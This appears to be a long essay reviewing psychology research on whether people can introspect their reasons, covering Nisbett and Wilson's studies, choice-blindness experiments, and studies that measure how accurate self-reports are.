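Nisbett and Wilson were wary of relying on experiments full of deception, so they ran a series of small studies of ordinary judgements. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. When asked immediately afterwards to explain their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember nearly all of them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

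Those reasons may often have been correct. If 10% of students would have named the target without any cue and 20% named it with one, then about half of the cued students who named it would have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. A young man who said he named Tide because his mother used it could be telling the truth. The experiment does show, however, that the students as a group left out a cause that mattered for many of them.

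When the researchers asked directly whether the word pairs could have had an effect, about a third of the students said that they probably had. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of the number actually influenced. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the reports outnumbered the estimated cases by more than two to one. So the students who acknowledged the cues seem to have been guessing as well.

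Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The 52 participants chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. A larger study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers by changing the smell of clothes. They weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers tend to hold off on the first things they see and choose from the later ones.

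This experiment avoids one weakness of the word pairs. Because the stockings were identical, no difference in knit or sheerness can explain any shopper's preference. But some shoppers who denied that position affected them may have been right. With four pairs, about a quarter would have chosen the right-most pair by chance, and those who chose the left-most pair had resisted whatever pulled the others to the right. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

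Position and quality could both explain the choice. By the time a shopper reached the last pair, she had handled three others and was ready to decide, and that pair may have felt the sheerest to her. If so, "they felt sheerer" is a true report of what persuaded her, just as the letters do persuade Ruth when she reads Daniel's generously and Priya's suspiciously. But the shopper's report leaves out why they felt sheerer. Asking shoppers to rate each pair as they handled it would have helped to show whether this happened, but the published account mentions only a final choice.

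*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper about the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision for the decision process, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. It also objects that they treat remembering and reasoning as introspection. This is a good defence of introspection as a faculty, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the shopper's explanation, because he wants to know whether she would choose the same pair if it were on the left.

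The researchers did find one case in which people seemed to get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him. The experiment shows that his manner affected how they heard his accent. It does not rule out that the accent, once it irritated them, made them like him a little less.

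People sometimes have an obvious reason to deny an influence. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in many experiments that the more people witness someone in distress, such as a stranger apparently having a seizure in the next room, the less likely each of them is to help. They asked the volunteers about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the volunteers persistently claimed that the presence of others had made no difference. Saying otherwise would have meant admitting that they had left a stranger to suffer because somebody else might help. But when Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, and so had less to be ashamed of, those people also thought that the number of bystanders would not affect them or anyone else. So the volunteers may have sincerely shared a common but mistaken belief about when people help.

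### Influences that people imagined

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution, which most people could not find on their own, was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys in trees.

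With persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. Maier then found a reason to doubt even these reports. For some people, he twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless, before giving the useful one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the other had played any part. This is better evidence that people guess at causes than the stocking experiment is, since these people not only missed the real cause but credited the wrong one of two hints they had just seen, apparently because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution.

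Nisbett and Wilson found the same kind of mistake in a study of 152 students who read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read the whole passage, and others read a version that left out the description of the messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. The groups did not differ in how strongly the scene affected them. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the scene's impact.

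In a third study, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some watched while a power saw ran in the hall, and others watched with the projector out of focus. Neither affected their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who had heard the saw said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The experimenter had just apologised for the poor viewing conditions, which may have suggested to the students that the conditions should have mattered. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred picture wrongly blamed the focus, a result Nisbett and Wilson called their one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

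Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Their studies therefore show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are in general. The researchers add that their attempt to select such situations failed, and their predictions were no more accurate than the volunteers' reports. Most of the factors they had expected to influence people had no effect, and many they had expected to have no effect influenced them.

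This makes it harder to accuse them of setting traps. It also shows that trained psychologists could not guess what would happen in these situations. People are probably much better at explaining why they dislike a stranger who has just hit them, an example Nisbett and Wilson use themselves. They expected accurate reports when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and when there are few other plausible causes.

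### Shared theories in place of memories

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions from this evidence. First, people often can't report accurately how something affected their judgements. Sometimes they don't know that it was there, that they responded to it, or that they were making an inference. Second, people may explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly cause it, using theories they largely share with everyone else, instead of remembering how they reached it. Third, even when their explanation is right, it is because the plausible cause happened to be the real one, not because they observed it.

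Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies had not been present. The check uses private information, since only he knows who his enemies are, but working out the reason does not. In support, they report that people who only read descriptions of several experiments predicted much the same influences as the volunteers claimed, including the wrong ones.

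The second conclusion explains why the mistakes were so similar from one volunteer to the next, and why people so rarely said that they didn't know. The third is harder to support, because the man at the party would give the same answer whether he had observed the cause of his enjoyment or guessed it correctly. If every correct report counts as a lucky use of a theory, no answer he gave could be evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson avoid this difficulty with a stricter test, in which a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation. The stocking and word-pair studies were designed to show errors, so they provide little evidence of how often people would pass this test.

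If people do judge their reasons by plausibility, their errors should be worst when the real causes seem implausible. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the order in which they saw things, the comparisons they made along the way, tone of voice and posture, and things that didn't happen. A colleague wondering what shaped Ruth's opinion of Daniel could reasonably suspect the order of the interviews or someone else's failure to smile. Ruth would be unlikely to mention either, because neither sounds like a reason to hire anybody.

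People also rarely find out that they were wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can usually find some in his life. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him.

### Whether the questions hid what people knew

The volunteers may have noticed an influence and forgotten it before anyone asked, or the question may have been too vague to draw out what they knew. Forgetting is a serious worry in the insomnia study, where people had to explain whole nights in an interview after the experiment was over. It is less serious in the word-pair study, where the questions came immediately. Still, Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies don't show that people could *never* report correctly. To test that, a researcher would have to interrupt people in the middle of a judgement, tell them in advance to watch their own thinking, or train them to do it.

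Earlier experiments on learning show how much the questioning can matter. Volunteers said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "uh-huh" or "good" after one type of word, such as plural nouns. The volunteers began to say more words of that type, and the first researchers reported that the volunteers had no idea why. Later researchers questioned their volunteers more thoroughly and concluded that everyone who had learned the pattern was aware of the approval and its effect. But thorough questions can give people the idea, because asking whether they noticed the experimenter saying "good" after plurals more or less tells them that he did.

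Rosenfeld and Baer got around part of this problem in 1969 by letting the volunteer believe that he was the experimenter. The supposed subject, who was working with the researchers, rewarded him for a particular behaviour, and he showed no awareness of this even under extensive questioning. His ignorance is easier to believe because he had little reason to suspect that anybody was studying him. His role also meant that he was paying attention to somebody else's behaviour rather than his own.

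Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental research programme was continuing it.

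## Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend a choice they did not make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall were among the Swedish researchers who complained in 2006 that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. They had started their own research programme the year before. With two colleagues, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On a few rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people accepted it and explained why they had preferred it. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

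The swap avoids a weakness of the older experiments, which could not show that any particular person's explanation was wrong. A shopper who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced her may have been right, but a participant who explains why she picked a face she turned down cannot be. If she believes her explanation, she is mistaken about herself. Much of the argument over these experiments has been about whether participants believe what they say.

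### The faces and the reasons

*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) summarises the 2005 results. Each of the 120 participants chose between the faces in 15 pairs, and in three of those pairs the chosen face was swapped for the other. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. They noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Even with unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%.

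When asked for their reasons, people said things like "I chose her because she smiled". Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the answers about swapped choices just as emotional, detailed and certain as the answers about real ones.

Johansson and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2006. They wanted examples of confabulation to compare with ordinary explanations, because Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that every explanation contains some confabulation and nobody knew what a genuine explanation would look like. Eighty new participants gave 480 explanations. After removing the swaps that people had noticed (27.5% of them) and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. With some participants, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep them talking for up to a minute, in case longer answers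 would show a clearer difference. The researchers counted types of words and used a statistical method that groups texts by word use, but found very few differences between the two sets. One person said of a face she had really chosen, "It was her eyes that struck me right away". Another said of a swapped face, "Well it is the eyes, I like big eyes".

The comparison shows that a listener could not have picked out the mistaken explanations by how detailed, emotional or certain they were. This may be because people make up their reasons on the spot even for real choices. But the reasons for real choices could also be accurate and still sound like the mistaken ones, because participants were holding a photograph in both cases, and anyone can look at a face and find something to like about it.

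### Moral and political opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall and others tried the same switch with jam and tea in a shop. Most people failed to notice that they were tasting the jam they had just rejected, even when one was cinnamon-apple and the other grapefruit. The researchers then ran similar experiments on opinions.

In a 2012 study that Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe, people rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers secretly reversed two of the statements but not the ratings, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The experimenter read the view back ("So you do agree that...?") and asked for an explanation. People objected at once to about a third of the reversals of general moral principles, and said afterwards that they had noticed another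 8%. They objected to nearly half of the reversals of statements about current moral issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement.

People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to object to a reversal. People who had rated the statement itself more extremely were more likely to object, but those who had chosen the very top or bottom of the scale still let 31.3% of the reversals pass. Politically active participants noticed more reversals of statements about current issues, although a later study found no such advantage. People who noticed something odd tended to say that they must have misread the statement the first time. This explanation is reasonable, since a reversed statement can differ from the original by a single word, and it suggests that some people who accepted a reversal thought they were correcting their own mistake.

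### Whether the new choice lasts

People often don't return to their original preference when they choose again, as they should if they were only being polite. Participants who had defended the wrong face tended to pick that face when they later saw the same pair. In 2018 Strandberg, Hall and others reversed people's answers on health, education and the environment. For example, they told someone who strongly agreed with offering all pupils free homework help that he had strongly agreed with offering it to none. People accepted about half of the reversals. Their opinions moved towards the altered answers and were still different a week later. The shift was much larger in the group asked to explain the altered answer than in the group asked only to acknowledge it. Opinions did not change significantly on statements where the researchers had left the answers alone.

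*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis supervised by Johansson and Hall, reports a similar result for faces. In a brain-scanning experiment with 57 people, there was a 25% difference in how consistently they repeated their first choice after an unnoticed swap compared with no swap. Part of that difference may arise because people miss more swaps when their preference is weak, and weak preferences are the most likely to change anyway. The 2018 comparison is less open to this objection because both groups had accepted altered answers.

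Vogel also took part in a study in which pairs of people chose a flatmate from photographs. Many pairs did not notice that their choice had been swapped and jointly explained the wrong one. Their later choices shifted when they chose together again, but not when each chose alone. So at least sometimes, a swap changes what people say they decided together without changing what either of them likes.

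### What the reasons were about

In most of these experiments, the reasons people give are too vague to show where they came from. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used longer texts, which make the source of the reasons easier to identify. Fifty people recruited online read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

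One participant compared two replies explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the swapped-in reply. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the reply the person had chosen, and 71 were too general to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

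Wu takes the 69 as a sign that people remembered their choice without realising it. More simply, some people may have already had a reason in mind and typed it without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and explained their real choice anyway. Neither would be confabulating. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The figures are also approximate, because language models sorted the justifications, though Wu reports a manual check.

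The participants may have had little preference between the options. Their choices agreed with those of earlier raters only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### People who noticed and said nothing

Researchers had usually counted a swap as unnoticed if the participant did not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argued in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) that this is a mistake, because many people notice the swap but say nothing. They call this *covert detection*.

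Researchers showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which photograph in each pair had probably scored higher in an online competition. In 16 rounds, a photograph reappeared for five seconds before the person explained the choice aloud. In eight of those rounds, it was the one the person had not chosen. An eye tracker measured the person's pupils during the five seconds, since pupils widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special. They revealed the swaps only after this question, then asked people to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

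Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately but marked 84% of them as swapped afterwards, and they rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped. Ten people did not mention the swaps while explaining their choices, yet they later marked an average of 6.7 of the eight correctly. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph they were shown. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the wrong photograph. People who reported only some of the swaps mostly said they had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key or suspected a fault in the experiment.

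A second experiment, with 23 new participants, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the Lund group had. These participants immediately reported about as many swaps as those in the first experiment, but were much worse at marking the swaps later.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| All swaps marked afterwards | 84% | 43% |
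| Unreported swaps marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps marked afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked, per person | 0.7 | 1.9 |

In both experiments, people's pupils were wider when the wrong photograph appeared than when the right one did, including on swaps they did not report. Grassi and colleagues could use pupil size to tell swapped rounds from ordinary ones about 60 to 65% of the time, but not to tell reported swaps from unreported ones.

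### How far the challenge reaches

The evidence from the colour photographs is strong, but the marking test is not the best part of it. Someone who did not notice a swap could look at the sheet, remember liking one photograph and talking about the other, and realise only then what had happened. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this. It is especially likely for the first swap, which ten people reported at the time and 31 marked later, after they had seen seven more. The open question is harder to explain away. Thirty people mentioned the changed photographs before the researchers revealed anything, and only four gave an answer that left them out. (The other seven have no recorded answer.)

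The colour-photograph task also made it easy to play along. Participants were guessing what other people would like, so a man who had picked the sunset could honestly say why others might prefer the lake. Someone explaining why she herself finds a face attractive can't answer by describing other people's tastes.

In the face experiment, people marked 29% of the swaps they had not reported, well above their rate of wrong guesses. So they did notice some of these swaps, or at least remembered enough to work them out, but this is far from showing that they noticed most. The test probably also misses some swaps that people noticed without saying so, since they failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud.

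The pupil measurements do not settle whether people noticed the swaps. In the face experiment, pupils widened even on swaps that people neither reported nor marked. Those people may have noticed the swap and forgotten it, or their brains may have registered a mismatch that never reached awareness. Researchers also disagree about what a similar 2023 study from the Lund group, by Philip Pärnamets and others, found. According to Grassi and colleagues, it found wider pupils on unreported swaps, which its researchers attributed to mental effort. Vogel, whom Pärnamets supervised, says it found very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary rounds, and counts this as evidence against covert detection.

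Vogel has better evidence that people fail to notice some swaps. He ran a face experiment online with 200 people and told half of them that the computer would sometimes show the wrong face and that they should try to catch it. The warned group still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% among the others, and had no reason to keep quiet out of politeness. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues had written in 2005 that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they were looking for them. The gap between the two groups could come from people who noticed without saying so or from people who weren't paying attention.

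His other arguments are weaker. Several studies have found that people who care more about making a good impression, or who comply more readily, do not accept more swaps. But most of the silent participants in Grassi's first experiment kept quiet because they had misunderstood the task, which a questionnaire about politeness would not detect. Some researchers have asked people who had just missed a swap whether they would notice one, and many said they would. That is hard to explain if they had secretly noticed the swap, unless they were still pretending they hadn't.

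Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to the card trick. A computer can malfunction, but a card does not normally turn into a different card, so participants in the 2005 study had good reason to think they had misremembered. Saying that the card had changed would also have come close to accusing the experimenter of trickery. Grassi and colleagues also gave each participant more chances to notice, with eight swaps instead of three.

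People seem to be hardest to fool about things they knew before the experiment. In a study of familiar chocolate brands, children noticed about 85% of swaps. Adults who filled in a questionnaire about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in exams, noticed nearly all the changes to their answers.

### Reasons to doubt the experimenter

If people stay silent because they trust the experimenter more than themselves, they should speak up when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then clicked either a reason, such as "Eyes" or "Nose", or "I chose the other card". Between the eighth and ninth rounds, most students saw a fake Windows error. An actor playing a researcher came to fix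 it, and either seemed sure of himself or admitted that he didn't really know how.

On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the final swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. A second experiment, with 41 students, produced a similar short-lived effect when the actor, now posing as another participant, criticised or praised the laboratory in the waiting room. In a third, 442 people online read a welcome message suggesting that the researchers were either experienced or inexperienced, and the groups differed slightly, and only on the first swap.

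The students had reason to suspect a mistake but not a trick. They could blame the wrong face on someone else's mistake, so objecting no longer meant accusing anyone of deceit. Marchant and colleagues can't tell whether doubts about the researchers made people notice more swaps or made them more willing to report the ones they noticed. In the second and third experiments, people who doubted the researchers were also slightly more likely to reject a photograph that nobody had swapped, which suggests that they had become more willing to object.

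### Getting the choice wrong or changing it

Some people do miss the swap and believe what they say, and philosophers disagree about what they get wrong. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett imagine a girl, Anna, who asks her mother for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears, congratulates her on choosing vanilla and asks her why. Anna says that vanilla is a more delicate flavour. On their *choice error* interpretation, Anna still prefers chocolate and is mistaken about her own choice. On their *choice change* interpretation, her mother's remark has made her prefer vanilla, so she is right about what she now prefers but hasn't noticed that her preference changed.

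Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think that choice change explains at least some of the experiments better than choice blindness does, particularly those on moral and political opinions. They argue that we should believe people about their preferences unless we have a good reason not to, and that having said something else a few minutes earlier is not a good enough reason. People who defended the altered choice also often stick to it later, which fits this explanation.

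That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because giving reasons may itself produce much of the new preference. In the 2018 study, opinions moved much further when people had to explain the altered answer than when they only acknowledged it. Anna might be indifferent to vanilla when she starts her sentence about delicate flavours and like it slightly by the end. Her later choice of vanilla would then be a result of her explanation rather than evidence of what she wanted when her mother asked.

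Even if Anna's preference has changed, she is wrong about what she chose. People in the face experiments said "I chose her because she smiled" about women they had not chosen. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept this, but they think the word "confabulation" fits these cases poorly, since an ordinary confabulator knows what she chose and gets only the cause wrong. The definition used here still covers these cases because it does not require the speaker to be right about what she chose.

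Grassi and colleagues add that some people change their minds knowingly. Several of their participants said the two photographs were so alike that they just picked one. Someone like that can notice the swap, decide that the other photograph is just as good, and give honest reasons for liking it. She isn't mistaken about anything, and she is insincere only if she claims to have chosen it from the start.

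### The same answer from different people

Suppose somebody mixes up the panel's forms, and the chair asks Ruth why she ranked Priya first. Ruth actually ranked Daniel first, but she replies that Priya has the strongest references. She may have forgotten her ranking and believe what she is saying, in which case she is sincere but wrong about herself. Or she may remember it and assume the chair is testing whether she can argue the other side. She is then right about herself but, in the basic sense, insincere, though she means no harm. The experiments suggest that both happen, and the chair would hear the same words either way.

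People's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right about their own choices. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, asked 30 people to look at an image of a face overlaid on a spiral and to concentrate on whichever they liked. A computer guessed from their brain waves which one they were attending to and displayed its guess, except on a quarter of the rounds, when it displayed the opposite. Participants knew that this could happen. When they wrongly agreed with a false display, they were more confident than when they correctly rejected it, and this happened mostly when the brain signal was weak. Some of those confident mistakes may have been correct answers, because the computer guessed right only 78% of the time in training. When it guessed wrong and displayed the opposite of its guess, the display was true, so the researchers would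 have counted a participant who agreed with it as wrong when she was right.

The chair would do better to ask Ruth whether she noticed anything unusual, and to ask before telling her about the mix-up. If the chair asks "Why did you rank Priya first?", Ruth has to contradict the chair to say that the ranking is wrong. Ten of the 41 people in Grassi's first experiment never objected while explaining their choices, but most of those ten spoke up when asked whether they had noticed anything special. In the face experiment, 11 of the 20 people who answered this open question mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them, but afterward all 22 who answered said that they had noticed. If the chair tells Ruth about the mix-up and then asks whether she had spotted it, she will probably say yes, and may even believe it.

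## Experiments that score how accurate self-reports are

Experiments that hide a cause or swap a photograph are designed to catch people in a mistake. To find out how often people are right about what influenced their judgements, researchers have to measure the actual influences, including the obvious ones, and compare them with what people report. To tell introspection from good guessing, they also need an *observer control*, a group of outsiders who try to explain the same judgements.

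### Five facts about a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment of this kind that Nisbett ran with Bellows in 1977. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether readers learned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether they expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her, how intelligent she was, how sympathetic she would be to clients and how flexibly she would deal with them. Then they rated how much each of the five factors had influenced each judgement.

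The observers, who never saw the file, said how much each fact would influence them if they knew it about somebody. To measure the real effect of a fact, the researchers compared the average ratings of readers who had and hadn't learned it. They then correlated the reports with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means the reports tended to go the wrong way.

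| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers correctly reported what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because people commonly associate good grades with intelligence. The observers scored 0.98 on the same judgement without reading the file. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were worthless and the observers' guesses were about as bad. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common theories.

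Each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so they are less solid than they look. The agreement between the groups is also ambiguous, because a reader might remember being impressed by the grades while an observer only guesses that she was, and both would give the same answer. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that using this agreement as evidence against people's access to their own mental processes confounds the test.

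Twenty years later, Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students and three of the five facts. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. The impression group's reports matched the facts' real effects poorly, with a correlation of 0.25, while the memorising group's reports matched almost perfectly, at 0.97.

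Both groups gave much the same account of what had influenced them, and only their judgements differed, so the memorisers probably weren't better at introspection. Students who were forming an impression tended to hold the car accident against the applicant, while the memorisers thought it made her more sensitive to other people's problems, as common sense would suggest. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorisers had no opinion until someone asked for one, then applied the usual theories to the facts they remembered and gave the same theories as their reasons. On this account, Ruth's reasons for preferring Daniel would be more reliable if she had waited until she had all the facts and then judged them by conventional criteria.

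### Scoring individuals instead of averages

Smith and Miller, in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistics, because averages hide whether each person knew what had influenced her. They reanalyzed the data on the job applicant, comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant correlations. Readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to be the ones whose ratings were above average.

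Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence of access. But a woman who remembers giving the applicant a high mark for sympathy could work out that the accident must have counted in the applicant's favour. She would be using her own rating, which the observers didn't have, without having observed what produced it.

Critics also thought the original test was unfair because each reader had seen only one version of the file, so she couldn't know what she would have thought if the coffee had stayed in the cup. The researchers themselves could only find out by comparing groups. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that people in daily life also see only one version, since they meet a warm teacher or a cold one and never two who are otherwise identical. That is a good reason to expect mistakes in daily life, but it doesn't help to explain them, because people might fail such a test no matter how well they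 could observe their own thinking.

In later experiments, each person made many judgements, so researchers could estimate what influenced that person in particular. The results conflicted. MacCoun describes a 1981 study by Wright and Rip in which 140 high school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges. Each person then explained their own rankings and estimated what had mattered to the rest of the family. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them. This was a strict comparison, since the relatives had known each other for years and had just done the same task.

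Weiss and Brown had women record their moods every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. The women's later beliefs about what affected their moods were far from what the records showed, and outsiders gave almost the same answers as the women. People have no list of influences to consult when they explain a mood. Later research has mostly studied choices where they do have a list, such as choosing between colleges described in an experiment.

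### A hundred choices and nine attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,144 Americans recruited online, 723 as choosers and 421 as observers. Two groups of choosers picked between imaginary homes to rent. A third picked between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

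Each person made 100 choices between two options. A table compared the options on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The values changed from one pair to the next, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to so much that it completely determined their choices.

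To check these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices. In its simplest form, the model gives every attribute a weight between −1 and 1. It multiplies each weight by how the home scores on that attribute, from 0 to 1, and adds up the results to get the home's value. The chance that a person picks home A over home B depends on the difference between their values, V:

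P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The number β represents how consistently the person picks the better option. Fitting the model means finding the weights and the β that best account for all 100 choices. Suppose that Omar, an invented participant, chooses between homes with five attributes instead of nine:

| Attribute | Weight fitted to Omar's choices | Weight Omar reports | Weight an observer guesses |
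|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Kitchen quality | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Nearby traffic | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Decor | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Omar knows that he wants space and dislikes traffic. He thinks he cares about gardens, but his choices show that he cares much more about kitchens. His report has a correlation of 0.80 with the weights fitted to his choices, and the observer's report has a correlation of 0.64.

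A self-report this accurate can still mislead. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and they are otherwise the same. Under the fitted weights, A is worth 0.82 and B 0.77, so with a β of 4 Omar would pick A about 55% of the time. Under the weights he reports, A is worth 0.83 and B 0.45, so he would pick A 82% of the time. A letting agent who relied on his report would show him too many big homes with bad kitchens.

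People don't always weigh everything up like this. Some choose by a single attribute, and some count every attribute they care about equally. Some consider only which home is better on an attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including the full one. Morris and colleagues estimated which method each person had used and found that only 40% had used the full one. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, so they probably marked some people wrong for accurately describing a shortcut. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right method more than 80% of the time.

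### How well people did

The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half of the people choosing between homes relied on a single attribute, and anyone who could name it got a correlation close to 1. Without people who relied on one attribute, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People's scores also didn't depend only on knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked at each person's three most important attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

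People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. In the two studies about homes, 35% and 36% correctly named their whole method, and 47% did so for films. Guessing would have been right one time in six, so they did better than chance, but more than half got some part of it wrong.

Individuals vary widely around these averages, from near-perfect accuracy to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including attention, reasoning ability, experience of choosing homes or films, and questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had, but none predicted who was accurate. Some of the variation may be noise, since each score depends on only nine attributes. Still, asking someone how self-aware she is apparently won't tell a listener whether she understands her own choices.

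Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists, none of whom had heard of the task, to predict the results of the homes studies. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior professors were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The scientists' prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right, so they were too pessimistic only about whether people know what matters to them.

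### Better than someone who watched every choice

Each observer went through all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicking the option that person had chosen each time. The observer then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method, with a cash bonus for accuracy that the choosers had not been offered. This is a much harder test than the 1977 one, in which observers had only a summary of the facts and did not know what any particular reader had decided.

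The choosers still did better. Their average correlation for the weights was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method, though the statistical evidence for this advantage was weaker. The observers' high score for homes means that an attentive stranger could work out much of what a chooser could report about them.

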